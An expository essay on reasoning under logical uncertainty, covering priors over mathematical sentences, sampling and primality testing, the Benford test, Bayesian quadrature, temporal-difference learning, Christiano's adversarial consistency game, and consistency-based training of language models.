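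Eisenstat's main change was to treat the order of the draws as the order in which the reasoner learns the sentences. When she sees a proof of "A implies B", she updates on "the first sentence announced is *A implies B*", which is more specific than "A implies B" itself. In the toy table's row for "A implies B", A has a probability of 3/8, or 37.5%, compared with 34% after an ordinary update.

The difference is small here, but it keeps the probability of A between 20% and 80% until the announcements settle A. However many implications the manipulator has announced, A still has at least its original 20% chance of being drawn next, because rejecting other sentences can only increase that chance. The same is true of "not A". In general, a sentence's probability cannot fall below its own chance of selection or rise above 1 minus its negation's chance of selection.

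The probabilities also converge, even for sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. For any sentence x, some finite set of sentences is so large that the procedure would almost certainly settle x before drawing anything outside the set. The sentences in the set can be labelled true or false in only finitely many ways, so by some point the announcements will have ruled out every labelling they ever will. After that, a theorem connecting x to a sentence outside the set makes almost no difference to x's probability. The limit depends on which theorems the reasoner eventually sees, but not on their order. If she eventually sees all of them, the limit is a distribution over complete theories.

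For most sentences, though, the guaranteed range is too wide to be useful. The chances of selection add up to 1, so fewer than 100 sentences can have a chance above 1%. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* pointed out that all but finitely many sentences can therefore swing across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. If each character halves the chance, a conjecture of 100 characters has a chance of about 10⁻³⁰, and a manipulator could push its probability extremely close to 0 before reaching the limit. Convergence ensures that the swings eventually die out, but not that they do so in a practical amount of time.

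A reasoner using Eisenstat's prior also cannot learn how someone is selecting the proofs. Even after a thousand theorems that all count against x, the reasoner still expects the next sentence to come from the same fixed distribution. The prior does not settle the question of the ball pit, and it resists manipulation only because x always has a small chance of being announced next.

### Huang's tree of possibilities

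In *On Learning to Prove*, Daniel Huang develops an idea that the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka described in 1970. Huang distributes weight over descriptions of possible worlds that list the kinds of individuals that exist and how they relate to one another. He arranges the descriptions in a tree, where each step down considers one more individual. The weight of each description equals the total weight of the more detailed descriptions one step below it.

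A simple test can detect the contradictions in some descriptions. Other inconsistent descriptions pass the test at first, but every way of adding detail eventually leads to a contradiction that the test detects. Hintikka proved that enough added detail exposes every inconsistent description, although no program can compute in advance how much is needed. When the test refutes a description, Huang moves its weight to the nearest surviving alternatives in proportion to their existing weights. As long as only refuted descriptions start with weight 0, the weights converge to those of a logically omniscient reasoner.

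Unlike ordinary conditioning, Huang's update moves the weight of a refuted description to the closest branch that still contains unrefuted ones. Suppose a tree first divides on A and then on B, with the same probabilities as in the toy language. A proof that A implies B eliminates "A and not B", whose weight of 0.3 goes entirely to "A and B". The probability of A stays at 54%, where ordinary conditioning would reduce it to 34%. Huang proves that the weight of a consistent description never falls, which is why the method converges and why a series of implications cannot gradually reduce that weight. But this also means that a mathematician who followed the method could not lose confidence in a description because it had an implausible consequence, as people do with the axiom of choice. She would first have to refute every description below it in the tree.

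The tree is also far too large to use. Suppose the language has a single relation, "x is less than y", and descriptions mention two individuals.

1. The first individual either is or is not less than itself, which gives 2 possibilities.
2. A second individual may or may not be less than the first, greater than the first, and less than itself. These three questions give 8 kinds of second individual.
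3. For any first individual, each of the 8 kinds may or may not exist, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. There are therefore 2 × 256 = 512 kinds of first individual.
4. Each of these 512 kinds may or may not exist in the world, so there are 2⁵¹² descriptions, or about 10¹⁵⁴.

With three individuals, the same calculation gives 2 to the power of 2^34,359,738,369. Huang calls this growth super-exponential and presents the method as a thought experiment. He suggests treating some combinations of properties as indistinguishable and adding distinctions only when needed. This would make the tree smaller, but the prover might miss some theorems.

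## Estimating from sampled and checked cases, and what that misses

The priors in the previous section take far too much computation for most questions. Working out some cases and generalising from them takes less. For example, a mathematician who wants to know what share of the first billion powers of 3 begin with the digit 1 can draw 1,000 of the exponents at random, use logarithms to find the first digit of each power, and count the 1s. The share of 1s in her sample is a *Monte Carlo estimate*.

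If the true share is p and she makes n draws, the typical size of her error is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.3 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.0145. About two samples in three give an estimate between 0.285 and 0.315, and about 95% give one between 0.27 and 0.33. She doesn't know p, but using her estimate in the formula gives almost the same answer.

The formula does not include the population size, so 1,000 draws would do just as well for the first 10¹⁰⁰ powers. But halving the standard error takes four times as many draws, and reducing it to 0.001 would take 210,000.

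### Testing whether a number is prime

Random draws can also answer a yes-or-no question with near certainty. The Miller–Rabin primality test, which Gary Miller and Michael Rabin developed in the 1970s, uses two facts about an odd prime n. If n does not divide a, then a^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. If the square of a number leaves remainder 1, the number itself leaves remainder 1 or n − 1. To test 221, we first write 220 as 4 × 55.

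1. Draw a number a at random from 2 to 219.
2. Find the remainders of a^55 and a^110 on division by 221.
3. If 221 is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or 220, or the second is 220. If neither holds, 221 is composite.

For a = 2 the remainders are 128 and 30, so 221 is composite. It equals 13 × 17, although the test does not reveal the factors. For a = 21 the remainders are 200 and 220, so 221 passes the test. Only four of the 218 possible values of a let 221 pass: 21, 47, 174 and 200. Rabin proved that at most a quarter of the possible values let any given odd composite number pass. Such a number therefore passes with 20 independently drawn values with a probability of at most 4⁻²⁰, which is less than one in a trillion. A computer can quickly run these 20 tests on numbers with hundreds of digits, many of which nobody could factor.

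This probability comes from the random choice of a. The number being tested is either prime or not, and the bound holds for each composite number separately. Someone who always used a = 2 would lose the guarantee. For example, 2,047 = 23 × 89 would pass every time, because 2¹¹ = 2,048 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2,047.

The figure 4⁻²⁰ is also not the probability that a number which survived 20 draws is composite. To find that, she needs a probability from before the test, which no amount of testing on this one number could supply. The prime number theorem implies that about one in 2,300 numbers of 1,000 digits is prime, so the odds start at roughly 2,300 to 1 in favour of composite. If a quarter of the draws could mislead, surviving one draw would reduce those odds only to 575 to 1, and surviving all 20 would reduce them to about two in a billion. Most composite numbers are much easier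 to expose than this worst case.

Computers usually generate random numbers with a deterministic program, so the draws are not really random. Owen (2019), in *Unreasonable effectiveness of Monte Carlo*, concedes that this seems to put sampling on the same footing as methods that treat a fixed function as random. He trusts the generators anyway, because statisticians have tested them heavily for decades. Someone who uses these draws to test whether a number is prime is, in effect, assuming that the generator's output is unrelated to that number. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a slower test that avoids this assumption because it makes no random draws, and it is always right.

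### The Benford test

Sampling requires cases that one can compute. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) considers a sequence whose terms are almost all too large to compute. The first term is 3³ = 27 and the second is 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. The third, written 3↑³3, is a tower of exponents 3^3^3^… containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes, and later terms are far larger still. Probably nobody will ever know the first digit of the third term.

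All these numbers are powers of 3, though. The power 3^k begins with a 1 exactly when the fractional part of k × log₁₀ 3 is below log₁₀ 2. Those fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the share of powers of 3 that begin with a 1 approaches log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30103. This is a case of Benford's law, which gives digit d a frequency of log₁₀(1 + 1/d). The exponents in the tower sequence are very special, so no theorem establishes that it follows the same law, but 0.301 is the only sensible answer for someone who must give a probability quickly. A method passes the *Benford test* if it runs within a set time limit and its probabilities for "the nth term begins with a 1" approach log₁₀ 2.

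A programmer could pass by writing 0.30103 into the program. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore define a general version, which covers any sequence of claims that looks like the flips of a biased coin. More exactly, every claim in the sequence has a proof or a disproof, a program can recognise the sequence's members within the time limit, and no such program can pick out a subsequence with a noticeably different frequency. If a program of k bits picks out claims, the share of true ones among the first m must stay within

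c × k × √(log log m) / √m

of p, for some constant c. Real coin flips would satisfy this with probability 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a sequence an *irreducible pattern* with probability p.

The algorithm numbers all sentences. To give a probability to sentence N, it tries the candidates P = 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1.

1. It takes two short programs, X and Y, that both accept sentence N, and goes through the earlier sentences that both accept.
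2. It spends a limited time looking for a proof or disproof of each one, and stops counting at the first sentence it cannot settle.
3. If it settled Q sentences and a share F of them were true, the penalty for P is whichever is larger: the length of X in bits, or |F − P| × √Q divided by (length of Y × √(log log Q)).
4. For each Y it uses the X that gives the lowest penalty, and then it scores P by the worst Y. It returns the P with the best score.

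We can think of Y as an objection to P, that sentences of a certain kind are true with a different frequency, and of X as the best reply. If P is close to the true p, the pattern itself is a reply to every objection, because no short program can find a part of it where the frequency differs. If P is wrong, the pattern becomes an objection that no simple reply can answer, since every such reply leaves a frequency near p, and the penalty grows as more sentences are settled.

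Suppose X and Y are both 10 bits long and 30% of the sentences they share are true. After 10,000 settled sentences, P = 0.3 and P = 0.5 both have a penalty of 10, because the second term for 0.5 is only 1.3. After a million, that term reaches 12.3 and 0.5 has the larger penalty, so it takes a long record of settled sentences to detect even an error this large.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the algorithm's probabilities approach p on every irreducible pattern. It therefore passes the Benford test if the tower sequence is such a pattern, which they conjecture but cannot prove. The proof gives no useful estimate of when the probabilities get close to p. At present the record for the tower sequence contains only 27 and 7,625,597,484,987, neither of which begins with a 1. A mathematician can avoid relying on just these two terms by grouping the third term with ordinary powers of 3, since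 she can check as many of those as she likes. The algorithm can't easily do the same, because a class containing both the third term and the powers adds nothing to the record after the algorithm reaches the claim about 3↑³3. As MIRI noted, part of the problem is deciding which claims are similar.

### Questions with too few cases

Sampling cannot supply a probability for Goldbach's conjecture, which is a single claim that nobody drew from a population of conjectures.

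Even when there seems to be a population to sample from, the choice of population can determine the estimate. Fermat numbers have the form 2^(2^n) + 1. The first five, from n = 0 to 4, are prime, and the next 28 are composite. Nobody knows whether the one for n = 33 is prime. Someone who goes by all 33 known cases gives it a 15% chance, since five of them are prime. Someone who counts only those after the fifth finds no primes in 28. Among all numbers of that size, about one in 6 billion is prime, though this figure doesn't account for a Fermat number's lack of small factors. It is still the best starting point, because the prime number theorem explains why the five tiny cases are a poor guide to an enormous one, which we couldn't learn from the record alone.

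Rare events pose a different problem, because the population is clear but the sample contains none of the cases that matter. If 1,000 draws produce no hits, the standard error formula gives zero, as though the rate were known exactly. A better method is to find the highest true rate that would not make this result surprising. At a rate of 0.003, the chance of 1,000 misses is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 0.003 is the usual 95% upper limit.

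The real rate can be far lower than the upper limit from sampling. Below 25 billion, 4,842 composite numbers pass the Miller–Rabin test with a = 2, or roughly one number in 5 million. A thousand random draws would almost certainly include none of them, and the upper limit would be about 15,000 times the real rate. Lowering the limit to one in 5 million would take about 15 million draws without a hit. An argument about why a composite number passes might establish a limit that low much faster. A goal in later work on heuristic estimators is to find methods that do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation.

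### Answers that never arrive

The Benford algorithm learns only from sentences that it can settle. If a class contains a sentence with neither a proof nor a disproof, the count stops there for good. For an undecidable sentence taken by itself, Garrabrant and colleagues could not say whether the algorithm's probabilities converge at all. (They treat a single sentence as the sequence "A", "not not A", "not not not not A" and so on. The probabilities approach 1 along this sequence if A has a proof, and 0 if it has a disproof.)

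Long delays can make a good forecaster look worse than a lucky one, even if every answer eventually comes. A forecaster might have to predict the same coin flip a hundred times before seeing it, then a second flip ten thousand times, then a third a million times, and so on. She gives 50% every time, which is the best anyone can do. But the latest flip always accounts for most of her predictions, so a rival who happened to guess it would score far better. Her average shortfall against the luckiest rival never shrinks to zero.

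MIRI's researchers studied this difficulty for computations of growing size. They report in their abstract that no method succeeds in general when delays have no limit, and that the best forecaster's average regret need not go to zero. Their algorithm avoids the difficulty by judging forecasters on a sparse selection of independent predictions, which in the example would mean counting one prediction per flip. It converges on the best predictions for well-behaved sequences, but the guarantees on how long that takes are very weak.

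A reasoner waiting for answers could meanwhile look for disagreements among her own probabilities, which requires no settled cases.

### Small numbers that mislead

Mathematicians can't choose a whole number at random so that all are equally likely. They check the smallest ones instead, and several claims that held in every case checked have turned out to be false.

George Pólya suggested in 1919 that, for every n from 2 upwards, at least half of the numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Franz Mertens had made a related conjecture in 1897 about a running total over the numbers from 1 to n. The total skips numbers with a repeated prime factor, adds 1 for each remaining number with an even number of prime factors, and subtracts 1 for each with an odd number. Mertens conjectured that after n = 1 it always stays between −√n and √n. The third claim concerns li(x),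 an integral of 1/ln t that estimates the number of primes up to x. Beyond the first few numbers, the estimate has been slightly too high in every case checked.

| Claim | Checked cases | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pólya's conjecture | true for every n below 906,150,257 | false at 906,150,257 |
| Mertens' conjecture | true at least up to 10¹⁶ | proved false in 1985, with no example known |
| li(x) exceeds the number of primes | true at least up to 10¹⁹ | proved false in 1914, with a failure known near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶ |

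In the third case, even random draws from much larger numbers would hardly help. John Littlewood proved in 1914 that the two quantities overtake each other infinitely often. But in 1994, assuming the Riemann hypothesis and one further conjecture, Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak estimated that li(x) is too low in only about 0.00000026 of cases, or roughly one in 4 million, on a scale that counts each power of ten equally.

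A random model can also mislead. If we replace the additions and subtractions in Mertens' total with coin flips, the total should lie outside the limits about a fifth of the time. This correctly suggests that the conjecture fails, but it also predicts many failures among the numbers mathematicians have checked, where there are none. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele eventually refuted the conjecture with a theoretical argument and a large computation about the Riemann zeta function. The computation drew on the structure of the problem, which a longer list of successes would not have revealed.

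In all three cases the decisive terms grow so slowly that 10¹⁶ is still small. Odlyzko remains agnostic about the Riemann hypothesis because of similarly slow behaviour.

### Relations that averages ignore

Let q be a prime that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, such as 7. The nonzero remainders of squares on division by 7 are 1, 2 and 4. Subtracting these from 7 gives the other nonzero remainders, 6, 5 and 3. For every such q and every nonzero remainder r, exactly one of r and q − r is the remainder of a square, so exactly half of the nonzero remainders belong to squares. Someone who ignores this and tests 1,000 random nonzero remainders does more arithmetic and gets only an estimate of about 0.5, with a standard error of 0.016.

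Using averages wastes even more information when judging individual claims. Once she has found that r is the remainder of a square, she can be certain that q − r is not. A method that uses only the overall frequency still gives a 50% probability that q − r is the remainder of a square. The theorem about the Benford algorithm doesn't cover such cases, because it assumes that no fast program can improve on the frequency.

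Estimates can also contradict each other. Suppose she samples a program's outputs and finds that 52% are divisible by 4, then takes a fresh sample and finds that 49% are even. Every number divisible by 4 is even, so the true share of even outputs cannot be the smaller one. If she had used the same draws for both estimates, they could not have conflicted, because each draw is a real case in which all the relations hold. But a shared set of draws is rarely available for open conjectures, whose frequencies come from separate track records.

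### O'Hagan's objection and Bayesian quadrature

Anthony O'Hagan's 1987 paper *Monte Carlo is Fundamentally Unsound* concerns numerical integration, which estimates a function's average over a range from its values at some points. The function is completely determined, so the uncertainty is about mathematics. *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations* (Hennig, Osborne and Girolami, 2015) uses the example exp(−sin²(3x) − x²), which a computer can evaluate in nanoseconds although its integral has no simple exact value.

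Rasmussen and Ghahramani's *Bayesian Monte Carlo* reports two of O'Hagan's objections. We can illustrate both with the average of eˣ between 0 and 1, which is e − 1, or about 1.718.

An estimate from random samples depends on how the points were chosen, even when the points and values are the same. Suppose someone estimates the average of eˣ between 0 and 1 from its values at 0.2 and 0.8, which are about 1.221 and 2.226. If she drew the points uniformly, her estimate is the average of the two values, 1.72. If she drew them with density 2x, which favours larger x, the standard correction divides each value by its density before averaging. Her estimate is then 2.22, although she knows the same facts about the function in both cases.

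O'Hagan's second objection is that plain averaging ignores where the points are. Suppose a third draw lands on 0.8 again. It adds no information, but the average rises from 1.72 to 1.89 because the function's value there, 2.226, now counts twice. Exact repeats are unlikely, but points that are close together cause much the same problem.

*Bayesian quadrature* avoids both faults. It starts from a prior probability distribution over functions, usually a Gaussian process. In a Gaussian process, the function's values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution, and a covariance function specifies how strongly the values at any two points are correlated. The reasoner conditions this prior on the values she has computed and gets a probability distribution for the integral. She can use its mean as her estimate, and its spread measures her remaining uncertainty.

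If the prior mean is zero, the estimate is a weighted sum of the computed values, with weights K⁻¹z, where K is the matrix of covariances between the computed points and z lists each point's average covariance with the whole range. The weights depend on where the points are, not on how she chose them. Points that lie close together tend to share the weight one of them would have alone.

If the prior treats the function as a random walk known as Brownian motion, the best guess between two computed points is a straight line. Mahsereci and Karvonen (2026) explain in *Bayesian Quadrature* that this gives the trapezoidal rule, which adds up the areas under those lines. The table compares the rule's errors for eˣ with the standard error of random sampling.

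| Points computed | Random sampling | Trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.15 | 0.0014 |
| 101 | 0.049 | 0.000014 |
| 1,001 | 0.016 | 0.00000014 |

Sampling would need about 118,000 draws to match the rule's accuracy with 11 points. Gauss–Legendre quadrature does even better by making a stronger assumption, that the function resembles a polynomial, and is accurate to within a millionth after three points. But Mahsereci and Karvonen also test a function with a sharp corner, for which this assumption is false and the advantage disappears.

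Rasmussen and Ghahramani compared Bayesian quadrature with simple sampling on a smooth function, using the same random points for both. With more than about ten points, the Bayesian error fell much faster. Bayesian quadrature even beat the best possible weighted sampling, which is unusable in practice because it requires knowing the answer. With fewer points, it was occasionally much worse than simple sampling, because the function could appear to vary more slowly than it did. The reported uncertainty was then far too small. On a harder problem, the method sometimes gave a negative estimate for a quantity that cannot be negative, because its prior included smoothness but not the known fact that the function is never below zero. Later methods include this fact but have to approximate the answer.

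### In defence of sampling

Sampling requires almost no assumptions about the function, which can be arbitrarily jagged as long as its values have finite variance. *Probabilistic Integration* (2015) points out that the error also falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, however many variables the function has. By contrast, a grid with ten points per variable would need 10²⁰ points for twenty variables.

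Owen thinks the greatest strength of sampling is that its error is so well understood. The sample itself can be used to calculate a 99% interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 2.58 standard errors. The gap between the interval's actual coverage and 99% shrinks in proportion to 1/n, much faster than the error in the estimate, so Owen says we know more about our error than about the quantity we want to estimate.

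The uncertainty estimate from Bayesian quadrature is only as good as its prior. In the example with 11 points, fitting the random walk's step size to the computed values gives a standard deviation of about 0.016 for the integral, roughly eleven times the actual error. A random walk is far rougher than eˣ, so the estimated uncertainty is much too large here, and with an excessively smooth prior it would be too small. Owen objects that people choose a Gaussian process largely because it is familiar and easy to compute with, so the resulting probability "is not anybody's belief".

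He also notes that solving for the weights usually takes time proportional to n³, while sampling takes time proportional to n. In one of his illustrations, a computer could handle 127 points with the Bayesian method or 2,048 with a classical one in the same time, and the classical method was far more accurate. Special choices of points and covariance reduce the Bayesian method's time to about n log n. If each evaluation is a long run of a climate model, the algebra takes very little time by comparison, so the better method is the one that makes better use of each point.

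O'Hagan's objections are right about how a reasoner should use points she already has, but they are weaker as advice about which method to choose, because a reasoner with a poor prior may prefer a wasteful estimate with a reliable margin of error. Owen recommends a classical technique that keeps much of the efficiency and much of the reliability. It approximates the function with one that can be integrated exactly, then samples only the difference. For eˣ, the approximation can be the straight line from 1 to e, whose average is (1 + e)/2, or about 1.859. The difference varies much less than the curve does, so with 11 draws the standard error falls from 0.15 to 0.019. If the line were a bad approximation, the interval would be wider but still valid.

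Sampling can also be combined with known facts to estimate how common primes are. A random sample of a thousand whole numbers near one million gives an estimate of the share of primes there with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. Exactly 8 of every 30 consecutive whole numbers have no factor of 2, 3 or 5. If the mathematician draws the thousand numbers only from these and multiplies the share that are prime by 8/30, the standard error falls below 0.4 points.

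## Learning from agreement between answers

Sampling works only when the reasoner eventually learns some of the correct answers. In *self-consistency learning*, she corrects her own answers because they disagree with one another, without waiting to see which is right. A mathematician does this when she revises her probabilities after noticing that she gave A a higher probability than B even though A implies B.

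Paul Christiano's essay *Learning and logic*, published on the explanatory website Arbital, proposes training a program in this way. Machine learning usually rewards a program for something its trainers can measure, such as the share of pictures it labels correctly. Christiano asks what to do when nobody can measure success. For example, we may have no external check on a program's answer for the mass of the Higgs boson.

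Christiano's simplest case is a function f that takes two inputs and outputs 0 or 1. It is easy to define but takes far too long to run. Given x, the program has to find a y for which f(x, y) = 1. If f ran quickly, the program could try many values of y and collect a reward for each success, but f is too slow for the program to ever receive one. He chose a problem from logic because the goal is perfectly precise, so the only difficulty is how to pursue it.

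### Replies that Christiano finds inadequate

One reply is to build a theorem prover and attach probabilities to its sentences. Christiano objects that logic is a good language for stating a problem but often a terrible one for thinking about it. Someone who learns how 100 things are ordered, for example, should picture them as 100 positions on a line instead of storing 4,950 inequalities. He wants a program to learn whichever internal representation works best, because such a program would improve as learning algorithms and computers do, while hand-written rules of inference would not.

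Another reply is to train the program on sentences simple enough to check, then trust it on harder ones. The program would have no training on the sentences that matter, and nobody could tell whether it was handling them correctly. Christiano thinks this approach might work for a simple function such as multiplication. But judging arbitrary mathematical claims takes a wide range of abilities, and he would not be surprised if a program that did well on easy sentences behaved absurdly on hard ones. Training it on people's best guesses about the hard sentences would only teach it to predict those guesses.

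### Two ways to learn from a random walk

An older contrast in *reinforcement learning*, the study of programs that learn from rewards, helps to explain what Christiano proposes instead, though the Arbital text does not mention it. In a simple game, a counter sits on one of five positions in a row, numbered 1 to 5. Each turn it moves one step left or right with equal probability, and the game ends when it leaves the row. Leaving on the left is worth 0 and leaving on the right is worth 1, so the value of a position is the probability that the counter will leave on the right.

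A Monte Carlo learner plays games to the end and averages the results. A game that starts in the middle lasts nine steps on average, and 100 such games give an estimate with a standard error of 0.05.

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, presented an alternative. A *temporal-difference* learner compares each prediction with the next prediction instead of the final result. In this game, when the counter moves from position s to position s′, the learner changes its estimate V(s) as follows:

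V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)].

Here α is a step size such as 0.1. Suppose every estimate starts at 0.5 and the first game finishes on the right. Only the last move changes an estimate, raising the one for position 5 from 0.5 to 0.55. If the counter moves from 4 to 5 in the next game, the estimate for 4 rises to 0.505. In this way, outcomes at the ends come to affect the estimates for positions further in.

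*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the trade-off. Monte Carlo results are right on average but vary a lot because they depend on every random move in the game. A temporal-difference update depends on only one move, so it varies less, but it is biased while the next estimate is wrong. On the five-position walk, Sutton's method converged faster with less data. *Temporal-Difference Networks* (2015) compares the methods on predictions of different lengths in another random walk. The methods did equally well one step ahead, but for longer predictions the Monte Carlo error grew while the temporal-difference error fell.

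A temporal-difference learner still has to watch the counter move, but someone who knows the rules of the game can work out the values without watching, because the value of each position must be the average of its neighbours' values. We can write v for the value of position 1.

1. Position 1 lies between the left end, worth 0, and position 2. So v is half the value of position 2, which must be 2v.
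2. The value of position 2 is the average of v and the value of position 3, so position 3 is worth 3v.
3. In the same way, position 4 is worth 4v, position 5 is worth 5v and the right end is worth 6v.
4. The right end is worth 1, so v = 1/6.

The five values are therefore 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6, and nobody has had to play a game. A computer can find them without algebra by starting with a guess and repeatedly replacing every value with the average of its neighbours:

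| Rounds of averaging | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.188 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.813 |
| 10 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.833 |

### What happens without the known ends

Now suppose we know that the left end is worth 0, but only that the right end is worth at most 1. By the averaging rule, the right end is still worth 6v, so v is at most 1/6 and the middle position is worth at most 1/2. Position 5 is also still worth five times as much as position 1. Since we know these proportions, learning the value of any position other than the left end would give us the rest.

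If we don't know the value at either end, any evenly spaced values satisfy the rule, and so does any constant. The answers of a learner that gives every position 0.9 agree perfectly. A learner that starts at 0.5 everywhere has no error to correct, so its values never change.

A false fact does as much damage as a missing one. If the learner believes that the right end is worth 0.6, it settles on 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and every check succeeds. The learner needs some fixed, true facts to start from, because agreement can only spread what it already has.

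Errors can also enter in the middle of a chain of estimates. *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (2019) considers a learner that overestimates one state because it wrongly generalises from another. A temporal-difference learner carries the mistake into its estimates of any state that leads there. A Monte Carlo learner largely avoids this because it compares its predictions with the results of finished games.

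### Checks on mathematical claims

Mathematics has many relations that can play the part of the averaging rule:

| Relation | Check |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Conjunction | P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) |
| Recursion, for example when each term is the previous term plus 3 | P(next term is even) = 1 − P(this term is even) |
| A slow and a fast computation of one quantity | The estimate of 1² + 2² + … + n² equals n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6 |

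The recursion behaves much like the random walk. If the first term is 4, the check determines whether every later term is odd or even. Without a known term, a learner could alternate between probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 forever and still pass the check.

The two computations in the last row are more useful because one of them is easy. Adding up a billion squares takes about a billion steps, but the formula takes only a few, so a learner that guesses the sum can compare its guess with the right answer. If both computations were too slow to run, the learner could only compare one guess with another.

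A failed check has to give the learner a number to reduce. Temporal-difference methods commonly use the squared difference between the two sides of an equation. If a program gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5, the total is 0.2 too high and the squared error is 0.04. In the Arbital essay, Christiano suggests using the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to the nearest consistent probabilities. Here those are 0.6 and 0.4, and the penalty is about 0.042. Training changes the program rather than just these two probabilities, so it also affects the program's answers to other questions.

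### Christiano's game

Christiano would train two programs together. One, P, gives a probability to any sentence. The other, A, looks for sentences to which P gives inconsistent probabilities. A earns a reward when it finds some, and P pays a penalty. P has to judge each sentence separately, as if by independent copies, so it cannot adjust one answer to fit another. A can use four kinds of challenge:

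1. The probability of a sentence must equal the total for its two parts, as in the conjunction check above.
2. If a sentence makes a claim about every x, adding one instance of the claim to it must leave its probability unchanged.
3. Two obviously equivalent sentences must have the same probability.
4. Any fact that has been observed must have probability 1.

If P could pass every possible challenge, its probabilities would correspond to a distribution over complete descriptions of a world that fit the observations. Christiano expects that P will never pass them all.

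The check on observed facts sets the scale of P's probabilities. Without it, P could pass every other check by giving every sentence a probability of 0, or by taking a coherent set of probabilities and halving them all, just as all the values in the random walk can shrink together when the right end is unknown. Christiano says the method could work without observations if A chose its challenges well. That is possible only if something else sets the scale, such as a rule that "X or not X" has probability 1.

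If A used only observed facts, P could ignore logic, and the game would reduce to ordinary training on known answers. P must learn from the other challenges how to judge sentences that nobody can check.

Suppose P is certain that 91 is prime, that 91 is not composite, that 7 does not divide 91 and that 7 × 13 is not 91. These answers agree with each other, but all of them are wrong. A can expose the error by splitting the multiplication into 7 × 10 = 70, 7 × 3 = 21 and 70 + 21 = 91. Once P accepts each step, it has to accept that 7 × 13 = 91, so it can no longer call 91 prime. Christiano points out that A can force P to be right about any computation by going through the steps in this way.

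A can also use principles that its challenges do not include. Suppose P is confident that 0 has some property, and that whenever n has it, n + 1 does too, but doubts that 1,000,000 has it. Mathematical induction rules out this combination, but none of the four challenges includes that principle. A can still ask about 500,000, then about the midpoint of whichever half contains the larger drop in probability, and so on. After about 20 questions, it reaches two neighbouring numbers for which P's answers conflict with P's belief that n + 1 has the property whenever n does. The conflict may be tiny if the probability falls gradually over a million steps, though Christiano says a cleverer strategy can limit how much smaller it gets.

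### Which disagreements to look for

P will always be inconsistent somewhere, so A can keep winning by finding contradictions that nobody cares about. The game makes P consistent only on the kinds of questions that A tends to ask. After a year of removing contradictions about unrelated equations, P may be no better at estimating the probability of Goldbach's conjecture. In the Arbital essay, Christiano calls this problem the scheme's most important deficiency and says that without a solution "the whole thing is useless".

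Christiano considers three remedies. A could earn more for errors in sentences that P treats as correlated with the conjecture, but this relies on P's own estimates of relevance, which may be as poor as its other estimates. A third program could learn to score relevance, starting from the conjecture and giving high scores to sentences connected with other high-scoring ones. Christiano finds no principled reason to expect either of these to work. A could also earn more for finding errors in short sentences, but then P would have to detect every argument made up of short sentences, relevant or not, and he does not think this remedy can replace a measure of relevance.

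Christiano has another worry, which he considers less clearly fatal but perhaps more fundamental. P might learn that heuristic arguments, such as the one for twin primes, usually give good estimates. A might learn this too and use it to guess where P is wrong. But A is rewarded only for showing that P breaks one of the four rules, and a probability that ignores a good heuristic argument may break none of them. P then has little incentive to be as accurate as a human mathematician. Human judges could accept a wider range of objections, but A would then have an incentive to mislead them. The judges would also have to weigh partial inconsistencies against each other, which Christiano expects to be very difficult.

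### Language models that learn from their own agreement

Researchers have also used agreement to train language models, the programs behind chatbots, on questions without known answers. One method is to ask a model the same question several times and reward it when its final answers match, even if the reasoning differs. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes a reward equal to the negative of the answers' entropy, so the reward is highest when all the answers are the same. The paper reports that earlier work improved models' reasoning in a single language by training for consistency, and it extends the idea to several languages.

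Suppose a model answers a question eight times, giving 12 six times and 15 twice. The entropy of its answers is about 0.56, so the reward is −0.56. If it gives 15 all eight times, the reward rises to 0, the maximum, even if the right answer is 12. A model that answered 7 to every question would also get the maximum every time. This corresponds to giving every position in the random walk the same value.

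Such training can still help if the model's most common answer is usually right. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes a similar method that treats the majority answer as correct, and cites several studies which found that trained models' confidence is reliable enough to serve as a reward. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model answers it nine times. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right, the majority answer has about a 73% chance, so training mostly rewards the right answer. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority answer has about a 27% chance, and training mostly makes the model worse. The method therefore relies on the model's existing tendency to be right instead of on known ends. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, the model also writes the questions it practises on.

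Agreement between answers to *different* questions is a stricter test. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses a model to label examples that no human has labelled. The method looks for labels that the model can predict well from one another. Labelling everything "true" would make prediction easy, so the method also requires simple logical consistency. For instance, two different answers to the same mathematical question cannot both be true, and two texts cannot each be better than the other. A weight sets the balance between predictability and consistency. The researchers also used the method to train a version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet as a general assistant.

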